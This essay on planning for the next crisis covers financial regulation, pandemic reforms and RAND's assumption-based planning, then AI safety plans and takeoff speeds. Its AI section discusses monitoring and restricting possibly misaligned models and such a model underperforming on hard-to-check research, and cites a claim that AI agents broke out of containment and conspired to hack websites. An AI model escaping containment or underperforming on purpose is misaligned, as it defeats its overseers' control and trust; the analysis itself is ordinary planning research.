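ICI attacked the change in *Sold Under False Pretenses* (2025). Institutional prime funds open to the public fell from 25 to nine, and the assets of all institutional prime funds fell from $631 billion to $322 billion. ICI represents the companies that had to close or convert those funds. Most of the money that left went into government funds, which gained money in both runs. The shrinkage may therefore make the system safer, though companies that borrowed from prime funds have lost some of their lenders.

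ICI also warns that the fee could have unintended effects, and the concern is fair because an investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow can still save money by leaving today. But a small charge is less frightening than ten days without cash, and funds no longer publish a percentage that shows how close they are to a gate. Nobody will know how investors react until a fund has to charge the fee in a crisis.

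### A stress test that nobody updated

Regulators can also do harm by leaving a safeguard alone. Congress set up Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support American mortgage lending, and by mid-2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to calculate how much capital they would need to survive ten bad years. Capital is the money a company can lose before it can no longer pay its debts.

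OFHEO took almost ten years to build this stress test, which took effect in 2002. Economists called it state of the art. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies passed in all 24 quarters the test was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

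In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The first of the two main faults they found was that OFHEO had estimated how borrowers behave from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. In the older data, someone who had borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, newer data put the ratio at 16. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted.

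The second fault was the scenario for house prices. The law required OFHEO to look for the worst losses in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5 per cent of the population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed that national house prices would follow the path of that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. In the scenario, prices rose slightly for ten quarters and then fell by 11 per cent. In the real crisis they fell by 18 per cent, and the fall began at once. The delay made the scenario milder, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

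Frame and colleagues then reran the test with changes that OFHEO could have made. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have shown a shortage of capital for these mortgages in the last quarter of 2007, three quarters earlier than the original test. Adding credit scores, local unemployment and other data, and using the price path that followed, would have shown it in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

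Only the first change answers a criticism that could fairly have been made without hindsight. Nobody in 2002 had seen a national fall in house prices as steep as the one that came, and a regulator that demanded enough capital for any conceivable fall would have made mortgages very expensive. Frame and colleagues say that a scenario milder than the real crisis doesn't prove the test was badly designed, but they do think it fair to criticise the ten quarters of rising prices.

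OFHEO had reasons not to update the model. The law required a test that outsiders could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and figure, and any serious change meant another formal public process. Publishing these details helped the companies plan, but it let them take on whatever risks the model measured badly. The companies were also powerful opponents. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget.

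### Silicon Valley Bank and falling interest rates

The Federal Reserve's stress tests, which began in 2009, avoid OFHEO's first mistake because staff write new scenarios every year. But for years the severe scenario resembled the 2008 crisis, with a deep recession, falling property prices and very low interest rates. Short-term rates stayed near zero in the scenario published in February 2022 and fell back to near zero in the one published a year later. In reality, inflation rose sharply, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to at least 4.5 per cent between March 2022 and February 2023.

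The direction matters a great deal to a bank that owns long-term bonds. Take a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays $1.50 a year:

- If new bonds start to pay 4 per cent, nobody will give more than about $80 for it.
- If new bonds start to pay 0.5 per cent, it is worth about $110.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These were safe in the sense that mattered in 2008, because the borrower was almost certain to repay. By the end of 2022, however, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a loss nearly equal to its capital. A scenario with falling interest rates would have shown those bonds gaining value.

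The stress-test scenarios did not cause Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had grown so quickly that, under rules that regulators had loosened in 2019, it would not have taken its first Federal Reserve test until 2024. Even a scenario with rising rates would have missed much of the loss, because banks don't have to count falls in the value of bonds they plan to keep. The scenarios do show that supervisors can revise a test every year and still test for the same kind of crisis. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran additional tests in which rates rose and banks had to pay much more to keep their deposits. These tests copy the 2023 crisis, but together with the main scenario they at least cover rates moving in both directions.

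### South Korea and Taiwan

Some countries have benefited from preparing for the last crisis. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, and it spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, so people kept visiting them.

South Korea then changed its laws so that officials could approve new test kits quickly in an emergency and contact tracers could use phone locations and card payments to find out where infected people had been. The authorities had to publish those places. The disease-control agency also gained a higher rank in government and more trained investigators.

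On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, officials met test manufacturers and asked for kits. They approved the first on 4 February. At the end of February an outbreak centred on a church in Daegu produced thousands of cases, and the country brought it under control without a national lockdown. By the end of 2020 it had recorded about 900 deaths among 52 million people, or about 17 per million, compared with more than 1,000 per million in Britain.

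Taiwan changed its epidemic planning after the SARS outbreak of 2003, when officials sealed off a Taipei hospital with staff and patients inside. The next year the government set up a national command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. The government activated its epidemic command on 20 January, and officials soon linked travel records to health insurance records so that doctors could see who had been in affected areas. Taiwan recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020, in a population of nearly 24 million.

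Both governments were somewhat lucky that the next epidemic was caused by another coronavirus, but Covid-19 was a different disease from SARS and MERS and much harder to contain. If South Korea had learned only that MERS spreads in hospitals, it would have rebuilt its wards and been little better prepared for an outbreak at a church in Daegu. But its government had also fixed slow testing, slow tracing and official secrecy, problems that would hurt the response to almost any new infection.

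Comparing countries can't establish how much of the success came from these reforms. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and people in both places were already used to wearing masks. Canada's record is a reason not to give experience too much credit. After SARS killed 44 people there, a public inquiry studied the failures and the government created a national public health agency, but Canada still recorded about 400 Covid-19 deaths per million in 2020. New Zealand had no SARS outbreak, and its pandemic plan was for influenza. In March 2020 it dropped that plan's approach, closed its borders and locked down, and it recorded 25 Covid-19 deaths in total that year.

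Taiwan's advantage didn't last. It had vaccinated very few people when its first large outbreak came in May 2021, and its death toll passed 17,000 after the more infectious Omicron variant arrived. Good border controls had given it time, but they may also have made vaccination seem less urgent.

### How quickly people forget

South Korea and Taiwan kept their reforms going for five and sixteen years. Households are much less patient, as American flood insurance records show. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) compared the number of policies in communities before and after large regional floods. The number rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then drifted back to its old level over roughly nine years.

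The risk of flooding had hardly changed in those years. People can learn a little from a flood about how likely the next one is, but much less than the jump and decline in take-up would imply. Gallagher also found that take-up rose about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with ones that had. He thinks the pattern fits people who learn from each flood and then forget, or who know little about earlier floods.

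People moving house may explain part of the decline, since new residents may never have heard of the flood. In a 2012 study of the same federal programme, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that households typically kept a new policy for only two to four years, although flood insurance is most useful to those who hold it for decades.

Governments have more staff and longer records than households, but they depend on those households' votes. Reformers can win funding and pass laws in the first year or two after a disaster, but should expect both to be at risk later. This is a reason to use the early money and support for things that last, such as laws, laboratories and trained staff who have other work between emergencies. A stockpile, by contrast, has to be replaced every few years, and someone must vote for that after memory of the disaster has faded.

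Acting quickly also has a drawback, because a government that legislates in the first year after a crisis knows less about what went wrong than it would later. But haste can't explain the SEC's mistake in adopting redemption gates, which came nearly six years after the 2008 run on money market funds.

### Judging a reform before it takes effect

A reform is more likely to survive a different crisis if it addresses the mechanism behind the last one. One way to check is to describe the reform without naming the crisis. "Approve a test for an unknown virus within weeks" makes sense without any mention of MERS, but "hold enough capital for the 1980s housing bust in Oklahoma and its neighbours" is tied to one event. The mechanism is easy to misjudge, though. The SEC was trying to address the mechanism of runs when it let funds stop withdrawals, but investors run because they fear that waiting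 will cost them money, and the possibility of being unable to withdraw adds to that fear.

Planners also need to consider how people will behave once they know a rule exists. Deposit insurance reassures depositors before any payout, and the money market fund gates caused harm in 2020 before any fund had used one.

This suggests asking what a well-informed person would do the day before the rule applies to them. A Federal Reserve staff report had answered that question for the gates three months before the vote. Asking investors might also have produced the answer. JP Morgan did survey its institutional clients and told the SEC that they had seen the 30 per cent threshold as a "bright line", but not until 2022.

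In May 2020, a COVID-19 outbreak began in Seoul nightclubs, some of them popular with gay men. The South Korean authorities were publishing the places that infected people had visited, which helped tracers find contacts. But it also gave some clubgoers a reason to hide, because they feared that a test would expose them to their families and employers. Seoul's government responded by offering anonymous tests.

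## Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

After a crisis, investigators can trace the damage back to the assumption that failed, but planners have to find weak assumptions while the plan still seems to work. RAND's assumption-based planning is a method for doing this.

In 1987 the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command was working on Army 21, a study of how the Army might fight 30 years later. Its planners had projected current trends forward, and RAND's job was to consider other approaches. *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988) proposed that one group adapt current doctrine for the next 10 to 15 years, while a more speculative study compared contrasting visions 30 to 40 years ahead. Dewar and colleagues later developed a full planning method, published in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Army could no longer be sure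 who its main enemy would be even a few years ahead.

### Why planning from trends stopped working

Planners who work from trends collect data, project it forward and plan for the world that seems most likely, perhaps with a few variations. Dewar and colleagues think this is sensible when that world has at least an even chance of arriving. It did for much of the Cold War, because planners could expect the Soviet Union to remain the main threat for another 10 or 20 years. When many things are uncertain at once, even the most likely world may have only a small chance of arriving, and a plan written for it will probably be wrong.

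Another common approach was to plan for the worst case and treat everything else as a smaller version of it, much as British officials let one severe scenario represent a whole class of disease. In the Cold War, the worst case was a war in Central Europe that ended in a nuclear exchange. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, doubt that preparing for that war was ever adequate preparation for smaller conflicts. A worst case also combines many dangers, so when one of them recedes, planners can't tell which preparations to drop. Governments can instead pay for every option, as the United States did when it pursued three routes to an atomic bomb at once, but this was harder for the Army because its budget was shrinking.

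RAND's method starts from the plan and not from a picture of the future. It has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that plausible events could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts to show when an assumption is becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, or to break it if that would be better.
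5. Choose hedging actions, which leave the organisation better placed if an assumption fails.

The last three steps all depend on the first two, so a poor list of assumptions spoils everything after it.

The method also needs an existing plan that involves hard choices. Dewar and colleagues tried it on an Army list of desirable new equipment, ranked without regard to cost. They learned little, because the list covered nearly anything that might happen. The method became useful only after the Army had cut the list to fit a budget, since each cut reflected a belief about what the Army would not need.

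### Step 1: listing the assumptions

Dewar and colleagues treat even well-supported assertions as assumptions, because people often mistake their judgments for facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but analysts could only have estimated the number indirectly. Some people would have been just as sure that the Russian army would remain the greatest threat to the United States.

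Planners usually state some of their assumptions, because a superior told them to ("there will be a NATO in 15 years") or because they chose to ("there will be no major nuclear war"). The unstated ones are harder to find, since people may not have noticed them or may prefer not to discuss them. One Army document assumed without saying so that the country would still have a separate army in 15 years, which its writers had little reason to question in public.

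A plan's unstated assumptions tend to lie behind its choices. If an army decides to stress attack over defence, for example, its planners must expect attacking to work better. For each such choice, a reviewer can ask what would have to be true for it to be right. A promise to produce the best possible soldiers reveals little, since no army would plan to produce bad ones.

Dewar, Isaacson and Leed did this systematically in 1995, when the Army asked RAND to test Force XXI, its concept for fighting in the early twenty-first century. They rewrote the concept as pairs of assumptions and the actions that followed from them. An assumption with no action meant that the Army still had decisions to make. An action with no assumption was more interesting, because there was presumably a reason for it that nobody had written down. The greatest weakness they found was in operations other than war, such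 as peacekeeping. The Army expected well-trained combat troops to switch to this work if they had enough time and training, but its own planners kept pointing out how such missions differed from those in the concept.

In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011), a retired American general, looks for a plan's assumptions in its main tasks. His example is an order to evacuate Americans from a foreign country through collection points. One assumption is that people can reach them. If the order relies on hired aircraft, another is that someone will hire them out, which may be untrue once there is fighting.

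A plan can also create new assumptions. In his later book, Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper rival by refitting its factories in an untried way. The company may now need interest rates to stay stable for three years, although they had nothing to do with the original threat. Similarly, Gamelin's decision to send his reserve to Breda made France depend more heavily on the Ardennes being slow to cross.

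Planners will miss some of their own assumptions, so Dewar suggests showing their list of assumptions to outsiders, with a note that these are all the important ones the planners could think of. The outsiders then tend to add something that seems obvious to them. He reports that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

The next step is to ask whether the plan would change if each assumption failed, a question Marshall shortens to "So what?" Dewar and colleagues collected 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated, from the Army 21 documents and interviews with their writers. One was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so, but it would fight in much the same way alone, so the assumption did not count as important. Another was that America's long-range weapons would work against the enemy.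 If they did not, the whole concept was in doubt.

Dewar and colleagues published a sample of the list, and arguably only the unstated assumptions in it passed the test. The sample is small and comes from one document, but it suggests that a planner who checks only the stated assumptions may be checking the wrong ones.

### Step 2: finding what could break them

Almost any assumption will fail eventually, so planners have to fix a time horizon. Dewar and colleagues derive it from how long the preparations would take. Suppose an organisation has two assumptions to worry about:

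- One could fail in 25 years, and preparing for that would take 8 years. Since 25 − 8 = 17, the work can wait for 17 years.
- The other could fail in 20 years, and preparing for that would take 20 years. Since 20 − 20 = 0, the work has to start now.

The planning horizon should be 20 years, because nothing beyond that requires action today. Planners more commonly choose a round number or the date of the next budget.

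The planners then list changes that could plausibly happen within the plan's time horizon and would matter to the organisation. Dewar and colleagues stress that these are not predictions. They warn that technical experts often underestimate how quickly things can change, and that people ignore changes that seem to be someone else's business. According to them, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity, and Japanese firms came to dominate the market.

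For Army 21, RAND collected such changes with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds so that no strong personality can dominate. The organisers asked participants to imagine they had been asleep for the last 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none depending on the answer to another. They then had to guess the Army's roles and missions and how it fought.

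The organisers were interested in the questions and didn't need the guesses. Nobody asked about things they were sure would stay the same, so each question pointed to something an expert thought might change. Allowing only yes-or-no questions kept them concrete, and the imagined 30-year sleep made it harder to extend current events into the future.

Sixteen people started and 14 finished. In the first round they wrote their own questions, and in the second they saw everyone's questions and revised their lists. In the last round they ranked their questions and explained how each answer would affect the way the Army fought. The researchers then matched the questions to the assumptions from the first step and took four pairs into the next step.

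| Assumption | Question that could show it had failed |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will at least roughly match any enemy in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any country have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? |
| The new concept will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? |
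| America's long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been great advances in weapons, propulsion or transport? |

The matching was the least rigorous part, because Dewar and colleagues had no set procedure for it and relied on discussion among the people who had run the exercise. They think it is almost better to have outsiders suggest changes, since outsiders don't share the organisation's habits. By that standard the panel was narrow, because everyone on it worked at RAND and nearly half were serving officers on assignment there.

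Dewar reports that the work still led the Army to change its proposed doctrine to say explicitly that the United States had to keep its lead in long-range weapons. The lead lasted, so the exercise was never really tested on that point.

### Why unlikely failures should stay on the list

Planners are tempted to cut a long list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise against doing this early, but suggest that planners who have to cut should estimate the risk from each assumption's failure, roughly the importance of the failure multiplied by its probability, and drop the assumptions with the lowest risk. The organisation's leaders should take part, so that they know what they have chosen to ignore.

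Their example is the Army's old assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. They list five ways in which it could have failed:

- The Soviet threat could disappear.
- An enemy could overrun Europe.
- The Europeans could ask the Americans to leave.
- Public opinion at home could force a withdrawal.
- The United States could disband its army.

The threat disappeared, a scenario that planners would not have picked as the most plausible and might well have crossed off to save time.

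If they had crossed it off, the other four might still have marked the assumption as vulnerable. But the cause of a failure matters as much as the failure, because it determines what to prepare for. An army that leaves Europe because an enemy has overrun it needs to prepare for a much larger war, while an army that leaves because its enemy has gone needs to find new work and defend its budget.

### An AI plan that states its assumptions

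Few published plans list their own assumptions, which makes one by researchers at Google DeepMind unusually easy to examine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out how the company hoped to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper focuses on misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend. It lists five core assumptions.

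| Assumption | How it shapes the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep improving AI in the current way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Study safety methods that suit today's training |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it could be before 2030 | Prefer methods that developers could apply at short notice |
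| AI could speed up its own development | Use AI to speed up safety research as well |
| Ability will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow steadily | Test each generation of AI and leave more remote dangers for later |

RAND's test gives different results for different assumptions. Shah and colleagues treat superhuman AI, early arrival and faster progress as possibilities to prepare for. If AI stalled at human level, or took until 2060 to reach it, they would have chosen some of the wrong methods, but nobody would be in greater danger. The assumption of no sudden jumps is much more dangerous to get wrong. They acknowledge that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could do all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They can accept smaller surprises that are rare and confined to narrow skills.

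The assumption about current methods could fail in two ways. If progress within those methods stalled, much of the research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also disappear. If developers switched to a different way of building AI, many of the plans would no longer fit and the danger would remain. Planners therefore need to record how an assumption might fail as well as whether it might.

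At least one more important assumption appears outside the list, in a discussion of misuse. Shah and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to arise in advanced models built by a few central developers, who can therefore control access. They acknowledge that this could change if dangerous abilities came from combining many components, each easy for an outsider to rebuild. Someone who had slept until 2030 might ask whether the most dangerous abilities still come only from the leading developers' models. If the answer could plausibly be no, the assumption belongs on the list of vulnerable ones.

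The dangers a plan leaves out also reveal its assumptions. Shah and colleagues set aside the possibility that a model's goals might drift while it is in use, as it learns new concepts, because they judged models in early 2025 to be much too weak at that kind of learning. They add that developers should keep watching for it.

Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of RAND's work on uncertainty, thinks analysts should state their assumptions and also suggest ways to hedge in case those assumptions are wrong. Analysts often show a policymaker their main assumptions, wait for a sign of agreement and then present their results. Davis considers suggesting hedges more valuable than the last refinements to the main plan. Shah and colleagues are candid that they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if a new way of building AI took over, but they don't say what their company would do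 next.

### Does every condition have to hold?

A harsher criticism came from the blogger Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He considered DeepMind's plan the best that any leading AI company had published, as far as he knew, but thought it depended on too many things going right. "Alignment" in his list means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. He names eight conditions:

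1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace.
2. Once new abilities appear, there is enough time to respond.
3. Somebody can judge which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its faults are easy to spot, or people can manage without its being aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment and not on something more profitable.
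7. AI good enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's survival.
8. AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

Dickens does not put numbers on these, but it is easy to do so. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the others no more or less likely to fail. The chance that all eight hold is:

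0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If a plan depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the whole plan has only a 43 per cent chance of working. To give the whole plan a 90 per cent chance, each condition would need a chance of about 98.7 per cent.

But the conditions are probably not independent. If AI improves at a predictable pace, developers are also more likely to have time to respond, to know which abilities are dangerous and to test for them properly. Suppose the pace is predictable with a probability of 90 per cent, and that when it is, each of the next three conditions holds 98 per cent of the time. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 85 per cent, compared with 66 per cent if they were independent. With the other four conditions unchanged, the chance that all eight hold rises from 43 to 56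 per cent. It would be 90 per cent if all eight always held or failed together. If no two ever failed at the same time, it would be only 20 per cent, because the eight separate 10 per cent chances of failure would add up to 80 per cent.

Dickens also goes too far in writing that the whole plan fails if any one condition fails, because DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right goals. In case they fail, they also monitor the model and limit its access to other systems, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. If training had a 70 per cent chance of success, and the safeguards had a 70 per cent chance of preventing a disaster when training failed, the two together would work 91 per cent of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7).

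Dickens gives these two lines of defence as an example of what he wants more of. He notes that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to what matters, which is the chance that they all hold at once. He proposes that companies say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require plans for a range of scenarios, including different speeds of takeoff.

His criticism is strongest where the plan depends on AI systems to align their successors. Shah and colleagues say that only the first line of defence, training, makes this possible. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it would not make the model do its best on research that people find hard to check. A sudden jump in ability might also defeat both defences at once, and the safeguards would then work much less than 70 per cent of the time when they were needed.

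### Writing out what happens next

Some assumptions are hard to spot on a list because they concern what other people will do. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests finding them by having anyone with a policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. The writer has to say what happens next at each point, and check whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests, and if not, why not.

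The proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI rests on the assumption that they will find new work, as people did after earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers get, whether there are enough of them, and how long it will take AI to do those jobs too. An international agreement on AI safety rests on the assumption that countries will comply, but those that would otherwise be racing to develop AI will probably look for ways to break it.

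The group found a gap in its own plan this way while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a system that could outdo human programmers. The writers realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their current priorities.

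Writing out DeepMind's plan as a story would raise a question about the sixth of Dickens's conditions. If a test showed that a model had become dangerous while a rival was close behind, the writer would have to explain why the company gave its scarce computing power to alignment research when using it to build a better model would be more profitable. There may be a good reason, such as a law or an agreement with the rival.

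RAND also writes scenarios, but it starts by supposing that an assumption has failed and asks what the organisation should do. The AI Futures Project starts with the proposal and looks for the point where it fails. Its method suits proposals that are still vague, which RAND's method handles badly, but a scenario takes longer to read and check than a list.

The group admits that a detailed story can make its writers overconfident and fix their attention on a single future, so it recommends writing several with different starting points. One reader of the post argued that checking whether everyone follows their own interests works badly for governments whose leaders act out of pride or on a whim. A writer who assumes that every leader is rational is making another optimistic assumption.

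## AI plans and the assumed speed of progress

DeepMind's researchers planned on the assumption that AI would not suddenly jump in ability. Other planners expect a different course, and their expectations determine which preparations they think are worthwhile. A government with decades to prepare can pass a law, see how it works and amend it, but with only ten months it can use only what it already has.

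### Four courses AI could take

The oldest idea of AI takeoff is a sudden jump, in which a self-improving system far surpasses human ability within days, perhaps before anyone outside the project knows it exists. Few recent forecasts describe such a jump. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that many in his field already dismissed the idea as wildly implausible twenty years ago. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff in their forecasting model because developers can't benefit from a better method until they have trained a new AI model with it.

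Gradual progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as an unchanged trend with a single jump at a model called Mythos. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) With the company's internal models added, the scores show progress speeding up. A government that sees only released models may therefore need to plan for jumps even if none happens inside the company.

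The best-known account of acceleration over months is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company, then the rest of AI research, and passes the best human experts in every field by the end of 2027. The group called 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the evaluation organisation METR, cites economic models in which AI doing AI research creates a feedback loop that compresses many years of progress into months.

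Computing power could also hold back the loop. If a laboratory has to run each new idea on a thousand chips for a day, having AI generate ten times as many ideas would let it pick better ones to test, but its chips would still limit how many it could test. Progress would then speed up for a while before settling at a pace that depends on how fast companies can build data centres. Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), thinks the shortage would most plausibly appear late, after AI has already sped up research a good deal. He adds that some methods may work only in larger training runs, which better research cannot replace.

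Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. Their argument is about how quickly people put AI to use, so rapid progress in the models doesn't refute it. They also told readers who had adopted this view after a disappointing model release that they might have misunderstood it.

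That argument is weakest for AI research. A hospital may need ten years to change how it works, but an AI company can use a new model in its research the day the model finishes training. If research is the only kind of work that speeds up model development, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent a takeoff, although it may delay the effects that most people notice.

### What each course makes useful

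| Course | Time to legislate | Early warning incidents | AI that helps with safety research | Helping society adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | None, so only existing rules count | Few or none | No help, because nothing comes between weak AI and very strong AI | Comes too late |
| Acceleration over months | Enough to use powers agreed beforehand | Some, in quick succession | The main hope, for a short period | Mostly comes too late |
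| Computing power sets the pace | Enough for a law or two | Useful | Useful, but competes for the same chips | Can start in time |
| Slow spread | Enough to pass laws and revise them | The main way to learn | Helpful but not urgent | The main task |

A planner who expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities should focus mostly on what exists today, such as the security of data centres and the training methods developers already use. Spending on job retraining would make little sense. If AI progresses gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the priorities are nearly reversed, and emergency powers to stop a training run would probably go unused.

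DeepMind's plan to have AI speed up safety research is best suited to AI progress that accelerates over months, though the company would then have only a short time to use the plan before AI became dangerous. If chips limit progress, the company has longer, but every safety experiment takes the place of one that might have improved the next model. Safety work that needs a lot of thought and few chips would gain the most from having AI do research.

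Plans that rely on early warnings need the warnings to come in time and people to act on them. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. By September 2026, he writes, all of these had happened, and many people who had named such a sign responded by naming a harder one. The warnings had come gradually, as the sceptics expected, which made each one easier to get used to.

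Developers can also miss the point at which a warning applies. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's next report, from August, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

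### How fast AI moved in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* included enough dated figures for the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, to grade it later. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gave each figure a multiplier for the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so that 0.5 meant half as fast. Averaging within categories and then across them gave results between 58 and 66 per cent, which the group summed up as about 65 per cent. A plain average of all 15 predictions gave 75 per cent, but the group thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of them.

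The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on a standard programming test rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 per cent. The group assessed its own predictions, but it published every prediction and result for others to check.

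The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from January to December 2027. At 65 per cent of the speed:

- 21 months to the start of takeoff becomes 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
- 33 months to the end becomes 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow too, so it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with real events again and found them moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its speed.

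METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the reviewers studied the scores of released and unreleased models, staff numbers, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

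The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, either because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated or because the company tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

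METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence shows more clearly that progress sped up than by how much. Even the lowest estimate shows some acceleration, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress sped up once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period already included some of that earlier gain, so the doubling came on top of it.

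Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Her reasoning can be followed with round numbers:

1. Suppose better methods used to supply 60 per cent of progress and extra computing power the other 40 per cent. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if methods supply 160 instead of 60. They have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.
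2. Researchers find better methods by thinking and by running experiments. If both matter equally and the company has no more chips for experiments than before, the thinking has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure has to keep rising to hold the new pace.

Cotra's range for the second step is 4 to 9 times, and her final estimate is roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported being about 12 times as productive, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain because METR found in earlier research that people answer such surveys badly.

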